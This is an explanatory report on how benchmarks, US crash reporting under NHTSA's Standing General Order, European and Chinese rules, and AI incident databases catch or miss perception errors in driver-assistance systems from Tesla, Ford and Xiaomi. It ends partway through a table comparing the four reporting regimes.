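Many benchmarks score frames separately, while a car's camera films continuously. At 20 frames a second, a detector that reports a nonexistent obstacle in one frame out of 10,000 does so about every eight minutes. A car that braked each time would be impractical to drive, so production software may wait for several frames or a second sensor to agree. The car then brakes for fewer false detections than its detector produces, but reacts more slowly to real obstacles.

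Continuous video also gives the software more chances to find an object. If a detector finds a sign in half of all frames and its errors are independent, it will miss the sign in ten consecutive frames only about once in a thousand cases. But dirt on the lens or a low sun affects one frame after another, so the chance of missing the sign in all ten is higher. The frame score alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often the software finds signs with a clean camera and greatly overestimate it with a dirty one.

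Test conditions strongly affect results even when testers use production cars. The cars on the car park roof recognised ordinary signs in all 15 runs, but the signs were clean, the sun was bright, there was no traffic and the cars drove at 5 mph. Thatcham's cars did much worse on ordinary British roads. Even the EU approval test, which takes place on public roads, leaves out dirty signs and bad weather. A car can also do better on the road than in a test, because it may get the limit from its map when it misses a permanent sign. The signs on the roof were temporary and not on any map.

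Rare objects are a problem for any test, because a benchmark contains only what its makers happened to film or thought to include. It may have thousands of moving cars but no truck carrying traffic lights. When a rare object is included, its score is imprecise because there are so few examples. If there are only ten, one more miss lowers the score by ten percentage points.

The software in a car is usually a different program from the one in the research paper. The manufacturer has trained it on private data, combined it with other sensors and tuned it to avoid annoying customers. Wang and colleagues could see only the dashboard, so they could not explain why one car's stop sign recognition was more vulnerable than the research detectors. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that newer designs take a long time to reach production cars.

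Software updates can make a test result out of date. Tesla released two in early 2022 to reduce unexpected braking, and a test from the month before might have been misleading about the same car in April. Other cars' software changes much less. According to the NTSB, the two Fords that crashed in 2024 still had their factory-installed software, which was also the latest version, so an old test result still described the current software. Test results for frequently updated cars need to include the software version as well as the model name.

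Finally, a detection has to lead to the right action at the right time. The cars in the study by Wang and colleagues displayed a new speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign. This is correct because the old limit applies until then, but a tester who compared the display with each frame of video would count the sign as missed as the car approached it.

The Philadelphia crash is an example of the opposite problem. The stopped Elantra first appeared in the log about 13 metres before the collision, and a benchmark that scored only that moment could have counted a correct detection. Even with a perfect detector, Ford's cruise control would not have responded to the stopped car at that speed.

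## What does US incident reporting catch, and what does it miss?

Track tests and benchmarks are poor at finding rare errors, so US regulators rely heavily on reports of problems on the road. NHTSA receives complaints from vehicle owners, crash reports that companies must file under its Standing General Order, and quarterly early warning reports in which manufacturers list claims and known problems. The NTSB investigates a few crashes in much greater depth, but it can only recommend changes, not order a recall.

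The Order covers serious crashes, and the complaints cover problems that annoy or frighten owners enough to report them to the government. None of these channels were designed to count perception errors, so they may not record a car misreading a sign or braking for a shadow.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order on 29 June 2021 to 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing services. It replaced the Order that August without changing the substance, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). A second amendment took effect on 15 May 2023. Its main changes were a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and a revised definition of "engaged", according to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*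 (2023). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

The current criteria for Level 2 systems are in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and if at least one of these things happened:

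- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- an air bag deployed
- a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

The company has five days to report, counted from when it learns of the crash.

Since June 2025, under the third amendment, the need to tow a vehicle makes a crash reportable only for automated driving systems. The NTSB report of March 2026 still lists towing as a fifth criterion for Level 2 systems. If a Level 2 car hits a barrier and needs towing, the manufacturer no longer has to report the crash unless it meets one of the other criteria. The rules for automated driving systems are stricter throughout, and their operators must report many crashes that cause only property damage.

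The Order is broad within these limits. An air bag deployment counts if it happens in any of the vehicles involved. A car can be "involved" without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision, or if someone alleges that it did. Even an unverified customer claim starts the five-day reporting period. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

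### Three errors under the rules

A camera might misread a 60 sign as 80. If intelligent speed assistance (ISA) only displays the wrong limit, the Order does not apply, because ISA is not a Level 2 system. If a Level 2 system follows the reading and speeds up, the manufacturer has to report it only if a serious crash follows. Even then, the manufacturer may not know that a misread sign was involved. The Mach-E, for example, keeps no record of the limit it detects.

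If a car brakes hard on a motorway for a shadow and the driver behind swerves and misses it, no company has to report anything, because the Order defines a crash as a physical impact. If the car behind hits it, the manufacturer of the braking car has to report the crash only if a Level 2 system was on and the crash was serious enough. A crash that only dents a bumper doesn't qualify. If the driver was using only adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 system, the crash doesn't have to be reported, however serious it is. Some of the slowdowns in NHTSA's Tesla investigation PE22002 happened with cruise control alone.

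The fatal missed detection in Philadelphia met the criteria because BlueCruise was on and two people died. If the driver had been steering and controlling the speed herself, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) had missed the stopped Elantra in the same way, Ford would not have had to report the crash under the Order.

| What happens | Level 2 system on | Only AEB, ISA or cruise control on |
|---|---|---|
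| Misread speed limit, no crash | No report | No report |
| Phantom braking, no crash | No report | No report |
| Phantom braking, hit from behind, air bag deploys | Report | No report |
| Stopped car missed, someone dies | Report | No report |

A crash involving automatic emergency braking (AEB) reaches NHTSA under the Order only if the driver had a Level 2 system on within the previous 30 seconds. This leaves a large gap, because almost every new car has AEB and it works whenever the driver has not switched it off. The same limit applies to crashes involving false AEB activations, the subject of the Honda investigations, so the Order's crash files are of little use for judging how often AEB brakes falsely.

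### Two Tesla investigations, two different channels

NHTSA's closing documents list the sources of its reports. In PE22002, on needless slowdowns, the reports came from owners and Tesla's records. In PE24031, on crashes of cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in fog, glare and dust, they were mainly filed under the Order.

| Source | PE22002, slowdowns | PE24031, poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Owner complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 0 |
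| Manufacturer's records | 25,731 | 2 |
| Standing General Order or media | none listed | 7 |
| Early warning reports | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes among all reports | 0 | 9 |

Tesla had about 22 records of the slowdowns for every complaint NHTSA received. After removing duplicates, the agency counted 25,900 reports in total, only 169 more than Tesla had. If the duplicates are all complaints that Tesla also had on file, Tesla already had about 86% of the complaints owners made to NHTSA. NHTSA saw the rest of Tesla's records only because it opened an investigation and asked for them.

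The ratio of 22 to 1 can't be used as a general multiplier for complaints, because Tesla can collect data from its cars remotely and a company without that ability might hold far fewer records. Some of Tesla's records may also describe several slowdowns of the same car.

The early warning system produced nothing in either case. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, written to justify the Order, explains several of the system's weaknesses. Manufacturers report deaths and injuries only when someone outside the company makes a claim or alleges a defect, and small manufacturers don't have to report injuries at all. The reports arrive quarterly and do not identify cars with Level 2 systems.

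That explains why PE22002, where nobody alleged an injury, has no injury claims, but not why it has no early warning field reports. Manufacturers use these reports to pass on problems that staff, dealers or fleet operators have noticed in vehicles on the road. Tesla had more than 25,000 records of the slowdowns, but none appears in the field report column. NHTSA gives no reason. The records may not have met the legal definition of a field report, or Tesla may have filed them under a category that the investigators did not count.

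In PE24031, no owner complained to NHTSA about any of the nine crashes. People who have had a serious crash may deal with the police, an insurer or a lawyer and never think to complain to a safety agency. They may also not know that glare or fog impaired the cameras. Without the Order, NHTSA would probably have had to learn of these crashes from the press or from Tesla.

### How publicity changes the number of complaints

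Complaints have the widest scope of any channel, because an owner can complain about a false chime, a misread sign or a sudden stop whether or not a Level 2 system was on. But the number of complaints depends on two things that can change separately:

complaints = number of events × share of events that people report

Suppose a model brakes needlessly 100,000 times a month and owners report one event in 1,000. NHTSA receives 100 complaints a month. Then a newspaper writes about the problem and mentions NHTSA's complaint form, and the share rises to one in 250. NHTSA now receives 400 complaints a month, although the cars behave as before. Some owners also report events from last year, which raises the count further. When the press loses interest, the number falls again and the problem seems to have got better.

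Something like this probably happened with Tesla. NHTSA traces the trend to November 2021 and counts 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022. The rate rose from fewer than two a day to between four and five. NHTSA opened its investigation on 16 February, so the investigation cannot have caused this first rise, but the recall and the press coverage may have. The cars may also have been getting worse, and the complaints alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

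Complaint counts are good evidence that a problem exists, especially when hundreds of strangers describe the same behaviour, but poor evidence of how fast the problem is growing. They are also a bad basis for comparing brands, since some brands get far more press than others.

### Tesla's 2,439 reports and Ford's 35

Reporting under the Order depends on what each company knows. According to the NTSB, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. One other manufacturer reported 99 and another reported 60. Eight reported between 10 and 31, and nine reported fewer than 10. Ford filed 35 reports, but NHTSA's website shows 31, probably because the agency decided that some were unnecessary.

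Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of a crash. Telematics was the source of about 74% of reports in the database, and Tesla filed 95% of those. Based on these percentages, telematics was the source of only about a quarter of the other companies' reports.

The NTSB finds it implausible that Tesla's share of reported crashes reflects the true distribution, because more than half of the 2023 models from nine large manufacturers were capable of Level 2 driving. That argument is reasonable, but it is based on how many cars have the system, not how many miles are driven with it on. Many owners of General Motors cars with Super Cruise, for example, seldom or never used it. If Tesla drivers use their systems much more, Tesla should have more crashes to report.

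The NTSB's figures suggest that telematics explains a large part of the 70-fold difference between Tesla's and Ford's incident counts, but not all of it. Tesla listed telematics as the source for 83% of its reports, which leaves about 415 incidents that it learned of in other ways. Ford had at most two reports from telematics and at least 33 from other sources. Even without telematics, Tesla would have reported roughly 12 times as many incidents as Ford, and probably more, because customers would have told it about some of the other crashes. The rest of the difference could come from the number of cars, how much drivers use the system, how readily they contact the company, or a higher crash rate.

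### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators called about it. If they had not called, the Philadelphia crash might never have entered the database.

Both cars could send data to Ford, but Ford's telematics programmes did not transmit whether an air bag had deployed. In Philadelphia, the car called the emergency services through the driver's phone and sent crash data to Ford at the same time. That data contained nothing about BlueCruise because Ford had not designed the feature to include it.

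Ford hears about most incidents through its insurance service programme and then has to find out whether BlueCruise was on. Of the 35 reports, 16 came from drivers or their representatives and two from complaints to NHTSA. For 11, the database does not show how Ford found out. Telematics is the listed source for two, but one of those involved a truck Ford was using to test an automation system, and in the other the driver told Ford, according to the description.

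Some drivers don't know whether the system was on, and others may not mention it because they worry that the admission will count against them in court. If the manufacturer doesn't learn that the system was on from either the driver or the car's data, the Order doesn't require a report.

The NTSB concluded that the database "likely does not reflect the full extent" of Level 2 crashes in the United States. It recommended that NHTSA require new cars capable of Level 2 driving to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also recommended that crash recorders store whether the system was on, what alerts it gave and whether it had faults. NHTSA had planned to consider adding such data to its rule on recorders but dropped the plan in 2025.

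NHTSA itself warns on the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that manufacturers may not know of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and that nobody should assume the data are statistically representative. A company with better telematics may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. A buyer who used the database to choose a car could therefore avoid the manufacturer that monitors its cars best.

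### Tesla may have under-reported too

Crash reports can be incomplete even when cars send data automatically. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of the crashes in poor visibility during parts of the period it examined. It does not estimate how many crashes are missing or accuse Tesla of hiding any.

NHTSA's closing document lists Standing General Order report numbers for seven of the nine crashes. The other two crashes came from Tesla, and the document gives no reason for their missing numbers. They may have been too minor to require a report under the Order, or Tesla may have identified them only while preparing its answers to NHTSA.

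The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. Companies then had one day to report a fatal crash after receiving notice of it, but NHTSA does not give the date Tesla received notice, so the delay does not prove a violation. It shows that a company with some of the best telematics in the industry can take seven months to report a death, during which other drivers may be using the same software in the same conditions.

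### NTSB investigations: a few crashes in detail

The NTSB report mentions at least six crashes involving Level 2 systems that the agency has investigated since 2016. These are a tiny share of the roughly 2,870 incidents in the Order's database, and they are not a representative sample because the NTSB picks crashes for what it can learn from them.

Only an NTSB investigation has shown the public what a production car's software detected before a fatal crash. A report under the Standing General Order would have recorded the Philadelphia crash as two deaths involving a Ford with a Level 2 system on. The NTSB obtained the log, in which the Elantra first appears about 13 metres before impact. It needed Ford's help to do so, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. The NTSB concluded that without that support, neither it nor the local police could have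 determined whether BlueCruise was on.

### Missing miles, missing causes and redacted stories

The Order does not collect miles driven, so nobody can calculate crashes per mile from the public data. Suppose one manufacturer reports 100 crashes in a year and another reports ten. If drivers used the first system for 2 billion miles and the second for 100 million, the second had twice as many crashes per mile. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that companies report miles driven with automation on. In March 2026 it closed that recommendation and classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

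NHTSA replies that the Order is an early warning mechanism, not a way to compare technologies. The agency can request mileage from a company once it has opened an investigation, as it has done with Tesla, but researchers and buyers have no power to request it.

The data also lack a usable cause for each crash. NHTSA's description of the public files mentions such things as the road type, the object struck and whether the police investigated, but no code for a perception error. A reader has to look in the narrative, a free-text account that the company writes, to find out whether the system missed a vehicle, misjudged which lane it was in, or detected it and failed to brake. The company may not know the answer within five days, and although it must pass on new information it receives, it does not have to look for any.

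The narrative is also one of three fields that companies can ask to keep confidential. The other two are the automation version and whether the car was within the conditions the company designed the system for. In the narrative, the company must mark the specific words it considers confidential, and NHTSA asks it to keep these requests narrow. The agency withholds the marked text until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is justified.

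NHTSA's investigators see the full text of the reports, so redaction does not stop them from finding a defect, but it does limit what others can learn. For example, because of Tesla's redactions, the public cannot tell from the report on the fatal crash at a stop sign in New Jersey in July 2025 whether the car was using FSD or the simpler Autopilot.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US organisation that tests cars and campaigns for buyers, told NHTSA that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to keep details of public-road crashes confidential, though it accepts that some technical data may be trade secrets. That distinction seems right for most crash narratives. A competitor would learn little from "The car did not slow for a stopped vehicle", but might learn a good deal from a description of how the software weighs radar against the camera. NHTSA answered that federal law prevents it from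 releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential.

### Should companies report near misses?

NHTSA asked for comments on the Order in March 2026 because it needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to keep collecting the reports. Most of the 14 comments it received supported extending the Order for three years. Most also asked for changes, but NHTSA kept the Order as it was.

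One idea NHTSA rejected was requiring companies to report near misses and cases where the automation prevented an impact. It objected that this would increase the burden on companies. It also wants to focus on the kinds of report that have been most useful in its investigations, and has found that minor crashes are less likely to provide information it can act on.

The objection is sound if each near miss needs a separate report. Teslas on FSD drove 1.91 billion miles in North America in the first ten months of 2025. If drivers corrected the system only once every 100 miles, that would be about 19 million reports. Tesla says automatic emergency braking activates once every 28,000 miles with FSD on, so reporting only those activations would still produce about 68,000 reports. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year from the whole industry.

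Monthly totals would be much cheaper. A manufacturer whose cars already send data could automatically count AEB activations and hard braking and divide them by the miles driven. Separating false activations from real emergencies would require further analysis, but a sudden jump after a software update would give NHTSA a reason to ask questions. The agency's notice does not discuss this option. Manufacturers without suitable telematics could not provide the figures, and a rule covering only those with the data would again penalise the companies that monitor their cars.

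Apart from redaction, Consumer Reports' main concern is that a company has to report only the crashes it learns about. It wants any manufacturer with the technical ability to monitor its cars to be required to identify reportable crashes, and it cites Ford as the reason. It did not ask for near-miss reports. NHTSA responded to complaints about the definition of notice by pointing out that it already covers information from any source, in any form. This does not answer Consumer Reports' objection. The data that the Philadelphia car sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on, and Ford learned of both crashes only after other people drew attention to them.

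NHTSA also lists IIHS among the organisations that raised issues with the reporting requirements and the published data, but does not say what IIHS asked for.

### Verification and the 30-second window

Some commenters wanted an independent check on what companies report. NHTSA refused because verification would delay the reports and add to the cost. An allegation is enough to trigger a report because the agency wants to hear of a crash while the evidence is fresh. It compares the reports with police records, news stories and owner complaints to see whether companies are leaving out crashes.

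These checks can reveal a crash that a company failed to report, but they cannot reliably reveal that a Level 2 system was on. A police officer may not know that the car was steering itself, and in San Antonio and Philadelphia the police could not have found out from the cars without Ford's help.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the manufacturers' association, wants to shorten the reporting window from 30 seconds to five, in line with an international regulation that the EU applies. This would exclude crashes unrelated to the system, such as one that happens 25 seconds after the driver switches it off. It would also exclude crashes that the system helped to cause if the driver took over more than five seconds before impact.

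NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for handovers between car and driver and for driver confusion about which is in control. It also said that changing the window would make new reports harder to compare with old ones. That comparison is already difficult because NHTSA dropped towing as a reason to report Level 2 crashes in June 2025. A fall in reports after that date could reflect the new rule rather than safer cars.

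### How large is the burden?

The Alliance's most far-reaching proposal is to stop collecting Level 2 reports. The Alliance argues that the driver remains in control of these cars, that the number of such cars keeps growing, and that NHTSA would still have owner complaints and early warning reports. It also points out, correctly, that data without mileage are of limited use for comparisons.

PE24031 is strong evidence against relying on the other channels. NHTSA opened that case because of reports under the Order. At the time, it had no owner complaints or early warning reports about the crashes. NHTSA says Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, and it declined to stop requiring them.

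NHTSA and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation count different work when they assess the cost of reporting. NHTSA estimates that companies will file 3,704 initial Level 2 reports and 333 updates a year, each taking two hours. At the average labour cost of $126 an hour in its supporting statements, the total is about $1 million a year for 43 manufacturers. The Alliance objects that manufacturers must examine every crash they hear about to decide whether the Order applies, and that this takes far more time than filing the reports. It says manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under the early warning rules alone.

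The Alliance is right that the estimate should include the review. If each of those 18,000 cases took two hours to review, the cost would be about $4.5 million a year, or 29 cents for each of the roughly 15.7 million vehicles the industry sold for the 2025 model year. The real figure could be several times higher, because the Order covers more kinds of notice than the early warning rules and some cases need repeated checks, but it would still be small compared with the price of a car. The Alliance's comment gives no total.

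NHTSA's estimate of 3,704 reports is also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's figures, which imply an average of only about 640 incidents a year since 2021. NHTSA says its estimate fits the number of reports it has received under the revised rules. Reporting may have grown steeply, or the agencies may be counting differently, for instance if one crash produces several reports.

### The plan for a permanent rule

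The Order is temporary and has needed renewal every few years. The Alliance argues that a duty covering most new cars should go through formal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to comments before adopting the rule. In its May notice, NHTSA says it plans to write the Order into federal regulations through such a rule (RIN 2127-AM63), and it invites more data and research on the 30-second window.

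No published proposal has been found, so the rule was probably still in preparation in early December 2026. The current Order runs until April 2028. OMB's previous approval, from March 2023, was for three years, and no decision on its renewal has been found. The approval matters because, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB number. Companies were still filing reports in May 2026, the latest month in NHTSA's published data at the time of its notice.

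## How do Europe, China and AI incident databases record these errors?

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA looks for defects once the cars are on the road. In Europe, a national authority has to approve each type of car before anyone can sell it, and the manufacturer must keep reporting to that authority afterwards. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the EU applies and which took effect in September 2024, sets out these duties for Level 2 systems.

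Approval is based on an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of the cars in use. Some requirements are absolute, but for others the system only has to "aim to" comply, because no Level 2 system can handle every situation. A missed obstacle therefore does not automatically breach the rules.

### What manufacturers must report in Europe

A manufacturer must notify the approval authority "as soon as practical" when it learns of a safety-critical occurrence. Such an occurrence is a collision in which someone needed medical assistance or the car's own air bags or similar devices deployed. The collision counts only if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds.

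The five-second limit is less restrictive than it seems, because "on" includes stand-by, when the system is not steering or controlling the speed. A crash ten seconds after the driver brakes to take over still counts if braking only puts the system into stand-by, but not if it switches the system off. The system's design can therefore affect which crashes the manufacturer has to report.

The rules on air bags affect which phantom braking crashes are reported. If a car brakes for a shadow and a van hits it from behind, the van's air bags may be the only ones that deploy. That is enough for a report in the US, but in Europe someone must also need medical assistance. However, the European injury threshold is lower, since the US Order requires hospital treatment.

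The first notification may contain little more than the time, place and type of accident. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system was involved and report the result to the authority. If the system was probably one of the causes, the manufacturer must also describe any planned changes to the system's design. The US Order does not require such an investigation.

At least once a year, the manufacturer also reports the number of known safety-critical occurrences and the distance driven with the system active, from which the authority could calculate a crash rate. The report includes how often the system switched itself off and how often it acted because the driver did not respond. These counts provide little information about perception errors, because failing to detect a stopped car would not cause the system to switch itself off.

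Manufacturers report the share of distance for which the driver had set a speed above the limit the system had detected. This figure might hint at misread signs, because it would rise if cameras read limits too low, but it would also rise if more drivers were speeding.

The regulation does not cover automatic emergency braking (AEB) or cruise control used alone. It also excludes steering functions approved under the older UN Regulation 79, even when the car also controls its speed, unless the manufacturer declares them part of the newer kind of system. Many Level 2 cars on European roads may therefore be exempt from this reporting.

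The monitoring rules do not require anyone to publish the reports. Even the officials who write the regulation seem to have had little safety data. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked in January 2026 whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group answered that new versions added uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The meeting's chair said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome. The regulation had been in force for 16 months by then, but it may have covered too few cars to produce much data.

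### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 10 April 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). Tesla had applied under Regulation 171, with exemptions under Article 39, an EU provision for technology that existing rules do not allow. According to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026), the approval at first applied only in the Netherlands, and other EU countries could choose whether to recognise it.

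The exemptions made it unclear which reporting duties applied, so the European Transport Safety Council asked RDW in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate on 16 June, indicates that Tesla must report. RDW has raised the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly for now.

RDW also stated that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It did not define "relevant" or say whether FSD was on for the whole distance. Tesla later counted 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres of customers' driving with FSD in Europe. At that rate, 24 million kilometres would produce about three collisions on average, with about a 6% chance of none. The Dutch drivers may have been lucky, or RDW may have left out collisions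 it considered minor or someone else's fault. Outsiders can't check, because RDW says commercially sensitive information limits what it can release.

Errors without a collision don't trigger a notification. The public only learned that a Tesla displayed wrong speed limits around Brussels because a campaign group looked for such errors and told the press.

RDW says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, so US evidence is not a direct substitute for European data. RDW has also approved an update that renames the European version Tesla Assisted Driving, so anyone searching for incidents will need to use both names.

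### The EU AI Act does not fill the gap

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. But Article 2, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI in products covered by certain other EU laws, including the type-approval regulation for cars. When the European Commission writes new type-approval rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, but these do not include incident reporting. The authorities therefore have to learn of driver assistance errors in type-approved cars through vehicle law.

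### China's notice of February 2025

China introduced reporting duties on 25 February 2025, in a joint notice from its industry ministry (MIIT) and its market regulator (SAMR), which handles recalls. The notice's annex on crash and event reports, gov.cn's *智能网联汽车产品事件事故报告主要内容*, gives manufacturers 48 hours to report a crash that happens while a Level 2 system is in use, or 24 hours if the crash causes casualties or has a major social impact. The annex lists air bag deployments, injuries and deaths as examples but does not limit the duty to them, so manufacturers may also have to report minor crashes, such as those that only dent a bumper.

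Both agencies receive the report. It must include the state of the system, a preliminary judgement of the cause, any planned improvements and any dashcam recordings.

The deadline in the annex runs from the time of the crash, but the law firm CMS, in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, describes the duty as starting when the manufacturer learns of the crash. The difference matters for a company like Ford, which learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened.

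Every quarter, manufacturers must also report the number of cars with Level 2 systems and the hours and kilometres driven with the systems active. They report cases where a system switched itself off because of a fault or because it had exceeded its limits, and cases where it began a safe stop. An open category covers other events relevant to safety. The agencies could use it to ask about phantom braking, but CMS finds the notice unclear about how much detail they expect.

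The notice sets no penalties of its own, but under existing law a manufacturer that persistently fails to cooperate with a defect investigation can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $137,000) and, in severe cases, can lose its licence.

China is stricter about software updates. Manufacturers must file updates with the authorities, and updates that change a car's main technical parameters need a permit first. If an update removes a defect, the manufacturer must treat it as a recall and stop making and selling the defective cars. SAMR reviews the filings to prevent companies from using updates to hide defects. Under such a rule, Honda might have had to defend its decision to offer its 2026 braking update without a recall, though that would depend largely on who decides whether the behaviour is a defect.

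### The Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a month after the notice, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, at 116 km/h. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Kills Three* (2025) gives the timeline that Xiaomi released from the car's data:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:44:24 | The system detects an obstacle, warns the driver and begins to slow down |
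| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and brakes at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers slightly right and brakes at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts the time from warning to impact at no more than three seconds. The driver took over after about one second, faster than the 2.3-second average response time that TechNode cites from NHTSA, but the car slowed by only 19 km/h before it hit the barrier.

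In three seconds, at the average of the two speeds, the car would have covered about 89 metres. Braking at 8 m/s², it would need about 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h. If the system had braked hard when it issued the warning, it might have stopped the car in time. With only two seconds' warning, the car would have hit the barrier at roughly 35 km/h. These estimates assume that the system had detected the barrier itself and not, for example, a cone in front of it.

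AEB did not intervene. According to Xiaomi, it could brake for a stationary vehicle at night from up to 120 km/h, but it did not respond to cones, barriers or guardrails. TechNode links this limitation to the risk of false braking. The crash therefore seems to involve both late detection by the Level 2 system and a deliberate limit on AEB. The car had no lidar, which might have detected the barrier sooner.

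Fortune (2025) reported that the driver had also received alerts for not holding the steering wheel. But holding it would not have given her an earlier warning of the obstacle.

Xiaomi's timeline does not include what the sensors registered before the warning. The software may have detected the roadworks earlier but with too little confidence to act, or it may not have detected them until then. The NTSB published the log of the last two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, but no comparable independent account of the Xiaomi crash appears to be public.

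In September 2025, SAMR announced a recall of 116,887 SU7s, which Xiaomi would fix with a software update, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. In *Xiaomi recalls nearly 117,000 SU7 vehicles after fatal crash raises safety concerns*, Ren quotes the recall statement, which attributes the problem to "insufficient recognition capability" in certain scenarios. This shows that SAMR is willing to treat weak perception as a defect, but it does not establish the cause of the crash in Anhui.

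### The mandatory standard

China began work on a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems in January 2024, well before the crash. The final version, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*, 70% of new passenger cars in China now have Level 2 systems.

China's automotive standards committee explained the draft of September 2025 in 全国汽车标准化技术委员会's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025). The final text may differ, but several of the draft's requirements concern perception errors:

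- The car must get through a simulated roadworks zone without hitting anything, though AEB may help.
- Most track tests take place at the highest speed the driver can set, such as 120 km/h. The official US tests of the Ford Mustang Mach-E's AEB stopped at 25 mph.
- The system must aim not to brake hard without cause. If it does so during the road test, the testers consult the manufacturer's documents before deciding whether it has failed.
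- The car must record data that investigators can use to reconstruct a crash.

The road test lasts 72 hours for each of two road categories: motorways and similar roads, and roads such as city streets. At an average of 100 km/h, a car covers 7,200 km in 72 hours. If it brakes falsely once every 80,000 km, it has only about a 9% chance of doing so in that distance. The track tests are no better at revealing occasional errors, because the car takes each test only once.

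The draft also bans a default offset that would let the car cruise above the speed limit it has detected. Ford's system allows such an offset. The ban should reduce speeding when the system reads the limit correctly, but it could make errors more disruptive when the system reads the limit too low.

A separate standard will make AEB requirements mandatory for light vehicles from 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*.

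### What AI incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents don't depend on legally required reports and aren't limited to a fixed list of systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about an event and uses AI to summarise and classify the event. An event counts as an incident if it has caused harm and as a hazard if it could cause harm.

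The OECD entry *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* covers the end of NHTSA's investigation PE22002. According to its summary, no crashes or injuries were reported and the agency considered the risk low. The software still classified the event as an incident, on the grounds that a malfunction had "directly led to safety concerns". "Hazard" would have been a better label for the original slowdowns, and the news was only that the investigation had closed. A count of incidents by date would include a new one in 2026, although complaints about the problem had almost stopped by then.

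The Xiaomi SU7 crash has at least three OECD entries, so counting entries would count one crash as several incidents. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 AI-Driven Crash in China* (2025) covers the crash itself. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) covers the later news about regulation, and OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs Due to AI Driving Assist Safety* (2025) covers the recall.

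The first of these entries draws on more than 30 articles from three days. One of the generated explanations describes the car's system as Level 3, and several attribute the deaths to a malfunction that no investigation had established. These explanations repeat the uncertainty and mistakes of early news reports, so they are poor evidence of what a system perceived.

The databases are more useful for finding cases that official reporting leaves out. The AI Incident Database includes a Tesla that displayed the moon as a yellow traffic light, an error that would not count under any official crash-reporting rules. But someone had to film that error and draw attention to it, which rarely happens when an unremarkable car misreads a sign.

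### Comparing the four

The US column covers the current rules for Level 2 systems in the Standing General Order from NHTSA.

| | US Standing General Order | UN Regulation 171 | China's 2025 notice | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, hospital treatment, an air bag in any vehicle, or a vulnerable road user struck | Injury needing medical assistance, or the car's own air bags or similar devices | Apparently any crash during use | News coverage |
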